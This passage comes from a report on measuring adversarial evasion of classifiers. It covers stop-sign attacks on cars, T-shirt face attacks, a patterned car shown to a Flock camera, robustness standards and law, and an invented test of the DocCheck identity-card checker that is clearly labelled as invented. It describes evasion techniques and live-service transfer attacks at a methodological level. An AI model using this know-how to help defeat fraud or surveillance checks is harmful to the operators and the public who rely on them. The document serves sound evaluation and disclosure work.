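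The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. SIB includes both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. The white-box hiding attack works about three times as often as the false sign per frame, but the false sign succeeds on 87.6% of journeys and the hiding attack on 45.1%. One refinement raised the per-frame success of false signs by 22% but added less than two points per journey, because the simpler version already succeeded on 98.2% of journeys.

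Wang and colleagues suggest that memory of previously seen signs may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on real cars. Their results give this only weak support. C1, the one car without such a memory, resisted all six combinations, while C2, the only car that any attack fooled, has one. Differences between the cars' detectors and the surrogates could explain the low success rate even if memory had no effect.

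The slow driving may also have affected the result. The car has m = d/(v × t) chances to store a detection of the sign, where d is the distance over which it can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If d is 30 m and t is one second, a car has about 2 chances at 30 mph and about 13 at 5 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance, and must work at all of them, would succeed on 79% of journeys at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The rooftop test may therefore underestimate how well the same stickers would work on a road.

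The formulas also treat the moments as independent. If a sticker's effect depends mainly on the day's light or the car's software, it will tend to work throughout a drive or fail throughout, and multiplying the rates will underestimate the chance that the sign stays hidden. The two combinations that fooled C2 fit this pattern, since they kept the sign hidden during three long, slow approaches. The estimates per journey show how misleading an average over frames can be, but they can't replace counting complete drives.

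### Faces on T-shirts

Tests with people need more variation than tests with signs. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of physical attacks on recognition systems, found that physical testing was "minimal" and often an afterthought, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics researchers play too fast and loose with flashy findings*. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or the way the garment was worn, according to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). A pattern that works on one slim volunteer standing still may fail on other people, and someone who relies on it at a protest bears that risk. The review also found no discussion of consent procedures in the studies it covered, and it criticised public claims that went beyond what the tests had shown.

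A newer study of face recognition includes at least one of the missing controls. The attacker wears a T-shirt printed with another person's face, which requires no computed pattern and can stay hidden under a jacket until the wearer reaches the camera. According to Biometric Update's *T-shirts have become a facial recognition threat*, border authorities already regard such shirts as a potential risk. The researchers added 152 genuine presentations to an existing database of T-shirt attacks and built a detector that checks where each face lies relative to the body, so that it can identify a face in the middle of a chest as an attack.

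They report perfect detection on this database. However, zero false alarms in 152 genuine presentations is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2%, so a border crossing with 10,000 honest travellers a day could still have nearly 200 false alarms daily. The attacks in the database were also not designed to beat this detector. An adaptive attacker would try to move the printed face to where a real one belongs, and the result doesn't measure how often that would work.

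### A patterned car and Flock's cameras

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read licence plates and record a vehicle's make, model, colour and visible details such as roof racks. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, said he had fooled one. His project, noRecognition, generates patterns meant to stop detection software from recognising people and objects, and sells clothing printed with them. At the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the video producers Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns past a Flock camera. *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes him from an interview with the news site TechCrunch as saying, "We proved it was effective."

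Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported that the camera recorded the wrapped car but did not classify it as a car, and cautioned that this was a single test. The Czech report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (volny.centrum.cz) noted that nobody had yet published raw logs, a complete video or an independent audit.

The larger numbers in the coverage come from tests on surrogate models. Swearingen cites about 31 million tests, which Fast Company Middle East (2026) describes as digital. These tests are steps in a search, in which a program repeatedly tries a pattern and adjusts it, so they can't serve as the denominator of a success rate. TechSpot reports his claim that the program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source models he tested, including software used in systems "associated with" Flock's readers. The Czech report adds that, by the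 project's own account, no single pattern reliably defeats all 11. Both statements can be true if different patterns defeat different models, but someone who wears a shirt or wraps a car has to choose one pattern.

It is unclear whether the surrogates included a vehicle detector. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) described the project as clothing against person detection, face detection and face recognition. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blog post summarising the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. This list is second-hand and seems inconsistent with TechSpot's account. If the list is right, the 31 million tests provide evidence about people in simulated clothing but little about cars.

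Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that in Donut Media's video, released around the start of September, the deployed camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows. Swearingen says that a Flock camera saves no photo when its confidence is below 75%, but this threshold is not a published specification.

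Covering the windows adds more of the pattern, but it also hides the glass, which is one of the features that make a car look like a car. A plain wrap over the same surfaces would show which of the two mattered. According to the blog post, the project uses this kind of control for clothing, subtracting the success rate of a solid black garment of the same size. Carscoops mentions no such control for the car.

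Cameras also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, which is another reason to include controls. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to MN car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reports the company's claim that its readers accurately capture 93% of plates. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* cites Roseville, California, which reported correct readings only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car, but the range shows how much the baseline can vary. Three misses in a row would happen by chance 36% of the time if a camera missed 71% of ordinary cars, but almost never if it missed 7%.

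Even if a car wrap reliably evaded one camera, the driver would still risk detection on a longer trip, for the same reason that hiding a stop sign is hard. If a wrapped car has an independent 80% chance of evading each camera, it will pass ten cameras undetected on only 11% of trips. The wrap also makes the car unusually easy for people to spot.

Research on plate readers has a similar gap between the surrogate and the deployed product. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) put a pattern around the plate instead of over the whole car. Under optimal conditions, the pattern cut an open-source reader's accuracy by 60% and made it read a different, chosen plate number 18% of the time. The Yaris test has no such measured rates, but these come from a model the researchers could run themselves, so they don't establish that any police camera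 would fail the same way.

### Facts that a physical result must state

To judge a physical result, readers need to know the distance, the angle, the lighting, the number of objects and passes, the results for an unaltered object and for a randomly patterned one, and the final behavior of the whole system. The table compares the two tests on deployed systems.

| Fact | Traffic signs (Wang and colleagues) | Patterned car (Carscoops' account) |
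|---|---|---|
| Distance | From about 50 m up to the sign | Not given |
| Angle | Sign placed as US traffic law requires | Not given |
| Light | Sunny afternoons, 25,000 to 30,000 lux | Not given |
| Objects and passes | 12 altered signs, 3 drives per combination | One car, number of passes not given |
| Unaltered control | Shown on 15 of 15 drives | Detected with over 90% confidence |
| Randomly patterned control | None | None |
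| System-level consequence | Sign missing from the driver's display | Camera did not trigger |

Neither test used a random pattern as a control, so neither can show that its computed patterns did better than arbitrary stickers or vinyl of the same size. The team testing traffic signs needed just over two hours per car for 14 signs, so adding one randomly patterned sign would have taken about ten minutes more per car.

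## What a usable report contains

Evaluators reporting an evasion test can draw on researchers' advice, government guidance, an international standard in preparation and European law. These sources differ in how much of the measurement they specify.

### Guidance, standards and law

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the most detailed guidance, in the form of a checklist. A report that follows it states a precise threat model, tests adaptive attacks, and gives clean accuracy, a curve of attack success against the perturbation budget, and every attack setting. It also includes the code and the trained model, because a short paper rarely describes a defence completely. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the 2018 conference defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Later papers should also compare their results with corrected figures, so if an attack lowered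 a defence's claimed 99% accuracy to 80%, they should use 80%.

Readers can check some attack results using only the published curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A budget of 0.5 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the curve shows accuracy above chance at that budget, the attack failed.

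The checklist describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defence could satisfy all of them and still be useless, and Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest known in 2019, did not satisfy them all.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terminology of NIST, the US standards institute. It defines the types of attack and gives each an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. Its guidance is voluntary, and it recommends no acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use. It notes that results in the field routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods, but it doesn't supply a common test.

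It recommends judging defences on several properties at once. One defence is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. By this rule, the top network on RobustBench beats the one in row 10, because its clean and robust accuracy are both higher. It doesn't beat the undefended network in row 99, whose clean accuracy is about one percentage point higher.

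The 24029 series from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives background on existing methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network. Part 3 covers statistical methods. It was a draft in December 2025, and by June 2026 ISO/IEC had registered a final draft for approval. Under the December text, an organisation has to set and justify its pass mark before the assessment, so it can't choose one that suits the result. The draft also recommends checking the network again when it moves to hardware with different arithmetic. This matters because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, networks compressed to 8-bit numbers for phones can be less robust than the originals.

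The draft is much vaguer about the attack. It proposes measuring the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and names the fast gradient sign method and PGD as possible attacks, but doesn't specify the norm, budget, or number of steps or restarts. These omissions could determine whether a classifier passes. The MNIST network with logit squeezing had an error rate of 29.4% under the default attack and 95% under the thorough one, so if the maximum allowed error rate were 30%, it would pass only under the default attack.

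The draft also suggests treating low entropy, meaning predictions concentrated on one class, as a sign of robustness. This is misleading for evasion, because multiplying all of a network's logits by ten lowers the entropy without removing its adversarial examples.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 15*) applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Measures against attacks must cover adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article specifies no tests for these requirements and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

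The Act's use of "robustness" can also mislead. Article 15 covers adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity, while its paragraph on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that in machine learning, robustness covers changes in output from both adversarial and non-adversarial causes. A provider could therefore call a system robust in the Act's sense after testing it only with noise and poor lighting.

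*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns Article 15 of the EU AI Act into yes-or-no checks. One is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider would answer yes whether it tested with a ten-step attack or a thousand-step one.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

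The table compares the four sources. The checklist comes closest to specifying a measurement, but it has no legal force. Article 15 imposes a legal duty without specifying a measurement.

| | 2019 checklist | Vassilev and colleagues | ISO/IEC Part 3, December draft | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Researchers' advice | Voluntary guidance | Draft standard | Law for high-risk systems |
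| Threat model | Attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | Terms only | Domain of use and expected perturbations | Not specified |
| Budget | Stated, justified and plotted as a curve | Not specified | A fixed maximum of any size | Not specified |
| Attack effort | All settings, with checks for convergence | Not specified | Example attacks without settings | Not specified |
| Pass mark | None | None | Set in advance by the organisation | An "appropriate" level |

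### Laboratory and practical threat models

Researchers disagree about which attacker a report should assume. The argument for strict laboratory rules, as for norm budgets, is that anyone can repeat the test and compare the results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls norm budgets "highly limited" but still considers them useful for research. It also recommends assuming that the attacker knows the whole design, a rule from cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a fresh random number, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs.

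The paper gives three reasons to test a classifier: to stop real attackers, to find its worst-case behaviour, and to measure how far machine learning is from human ability. Only the first depends on who the attackers are. Finding worst-case behaviour calls for a deliberate search, which can find failures that random tests miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

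Those on the other side start with a company's decision about what to buy or build. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most businesses have no immediate need for a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because a safeguard outside the model works better. They cite a survey in which only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes the attacker has information that is seldom available in practice.

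Raff and colleagues support their argument with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

z = p × A

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate on unattacked inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy on unattacked inputs is less than 0.95 percentage points lower. This threshold assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that attacks on the robust model add no errors.

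A laboratory test can replace the second assumption with a measurement. For the CIFAR-10 networks, this raises the break-even point from 5.8% of inputs to the roughly 7% calculated earlier. But no laboratory test can measure p, the share of inputs that are attacks, or the cost of an error. An operator has to study its own attackers to estimate those, and there is little evidence about them, as the section on online filters explains.

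The two kinds of threat model therefore serve different purposes, and results under one cannot replace results under the other. A laboratory test measures how often a model fails when a capable attacker follows fixed rules, which a researcher needs to compare two defences. A practical test shows what a particular kind of attacker could achieve against the whole system, which is closer to what an operator needs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* shares the view that failure under a norm budget almost certainly means failure under more realistic threat models. That is plausible for attackers who may make larger changes, but the traffic-sign tests on real cars suggest it is less so for attackers who know less.

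Practical tests can still be precise. Raff and colleagues call for better benchmark threat models alongside the laboratory ones. An evaluator could specify an attacker who sees only the classifier's decision, may upload five versions of a picture and may make any edit that leaves the content readable. Other teams could repeat that test almost as easily as one with a perturbation limit of 8/255, although they would need people to judge readability.

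### A complete report on an invented classifier

The following example combines a laboratory test with a practical one. The classifier, DocCheck 4.1, and all its results are invented. Customers upload photographs of identity cards to open an account, and DocCheck scores each photograph for signs of tampering. It sends photographs that score at or above a threshold to a human reviewer and accepts the rest automatically.

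| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System version | DocCheck 4.1, build of 2 March 2026, including its resizing step and the 8-bit weights used in production |
| Attacker's goal | Acceptance of a tampered card without human review |
| Attacker's knowledge | Laboratory test: the whole system. Live test: only "accepted" or "under review" |
| Norm and budgets | ℓ∞ at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, measured on the saved file; any pixel may change |
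| Main attack | APGD on the difference between the two logits, with BPDA for rounding steps; 500 steps and 10 restarts, or 10,000 passes per photograph and budget |
| Second attack | Square Attack with 5,000 queries per photograph and budget |
| Failure checks | Without a budget, all 500 photographs accepted. At 4/255, no further successes with twice the steps. No success for Square Attack where APGD had failed. Planted adversarial examples found in 98 of 100 cases |
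| Operating threshold | Review at a score of 0.62 or more, chosen on 2,000 separate genuine photographs so that 1% go to review |
| Clean errors | 55 of 5,000 genuine photographs sent to review (1.1%); 20 of 500 tampered cards accepted (4%) |
| Sample | 500 cards drawn at random from 3,000 specimens that the test team had tampered with, one photograph of each |
| Human check | Card still readable in 100 of 100 altered photographs at 4/255 and in 97 of 100 at 8/255 |

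The results of the laboratory test need both denominators.

| Budget | Tampered cards accepted, of 500 | 95% interval | Overturned, of the 480 first sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 (4%) | 2.6% to 6.1% | – |
| 2/255 | 95 (19%) | 15.8% to 22.7% | 15.6% |
| 4/255 | 210 (42%) | 37.8% to 46.4% | 39.6% |
| 8/255 | 385 (77%) | 73.1% to 80.5% | 76.0% |

The attack missed two of the 100 planted examples, so it may also have missed a few real ones, which would make the true rates somewhat higher. The intervals apply only to cards from the same pool of specimens, not to real forgeries, which may look different.

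For the live test, the team drew 200 of the 500 photographs at random and altered them using a surrogate model at 4/255. With the operator's permission, it submitted up to five versions of each through the ordinary app between 9 and 11 March 2026, stopping when one was accepted.

| Photographs submitted to the live service | Accepted, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8 (4%) |
| With random noise of the same size, within five tries | 10 (5%) |
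| Altered by the attack, first try | 18 (9%) |
| Altered by the attack, within five tries | 30 (15%, interval 10.7% to 20.6%) |

The 30 successes took 908 uploads, and 878 of those went to human review, about 29 per success. The operator normally closes an account after three reviews but had switched this rule off for the test. With the rule on, an attacker would have needed about ten accounts for each success.

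At the same budget, the attack got 42% of the cards accepted in the laboratory and 15% on the live service. The live attacker didn't know the network's weights, which probably explains much of the gap. But the team tried only a transfer attack, so a patient attacker who learned from each decision might do better than 15%.

### One sentence for the public

Most people will see only a sentence or two about such a test. These data support the following one:

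"In a March 2026 test with account limits switched off, 30 of 200 tampered identity cards got past DocCheck 4.1 within five uploads of slightly altered images. When the images were unaltered, 8 got past."

They do not support this one:

"Fraudsters can beat DocCheck 77% of the time."

The 77% comes from an attacker who knew every weight of the network and could use the largest budget, and the test involved no fraudsters. A company's claim that "DocCheck stops 85% of forgeries" would be just as wrong, because the test team made the forgeries itself, tried one kind of attack on the live service and stopped after five uploads.

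Even the first sentence could mislead readers into taking 30 in 200 as the share of real forgeries that get through. Talluri found no user studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports, but he reviewed only nine sources. A simple precaution is to show the sentence to a few people outside the team, ask them what share of real forgeries DocCheck misses, and check that they answer that they can't tell from the sentence.

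### Reporting a flaw in a live service

A report on a research model can include everything needed to repeat the attack, but the same details about a live service could help people abuse it. The team should notify the operator first and agree on a publication date. The notice should include the original and altered files, the time of each upload, the service's responses and any version number it shows. With these, the operator can find the uploads in its logs and reproduce the error.

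The well-documented Proofpoint case, mentioned earlier as an entry in MITRE ATLAS, concerned an email filter. It is also listed as CVE-2019-20634 in CVE, the public list of security flaws. The CVE entry identifies the product and gives 8 September 2019 as the last date covered. According to the entry, scores in email headers leaked the information that made it possible to copy the filter. An operator can remove the scores, and customers learn that they may be exposed. The entry includes no ready-made attack emails, but it also gives no success rate or sample size, so it establishes a weakness without showing how often an attack would work.

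Until the operator fixes the flaw, the public version of a report should leave out the successful files, the program that made them and any settings tuned to the service. Some teams also withhold the product's name, as Wang and colleagues did with the four cars. Withholding the name gives attackers less to work with, but it prevents other researchers from checking the result on the same product and leaves owners unsure whether theirs is affected.

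Other researchers can still check much of the claim if the team publishes the threat model, the counts with their denominators, the controls and the dates. The team can also release the full attack code for an open surrogate model, since doing so exposes no service. For the live results, it could give the files to an independent tester in confidence. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the picture but would change if anyone altered the file. Access to the files matters because attackers also make mistakes, such as the oversized changes in the first re-test of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

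After a fix, the team should repeat the test on both the old files and new ones. Suppose DocCheck 4.2 sends to review all 30 cards that got through before. The operator may have blocked only those files, so the team runs the same attack on 200 new tampered cards, and 24 get through within five tries (12%). The fall from 15% to 12% is smaller than the 6.7-point margin of error for the difference between the two samples, so it is little evidence that the fix works on new cards.

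The retest also has to include genuine photographs, because the operator may simply have lowered the threshold. The team can allow for this by comparing both versions at thresholds that send the same 1.1% of genuine photographs to review. The team also needs to test the fixed version with a new adaptive attack designed for it.
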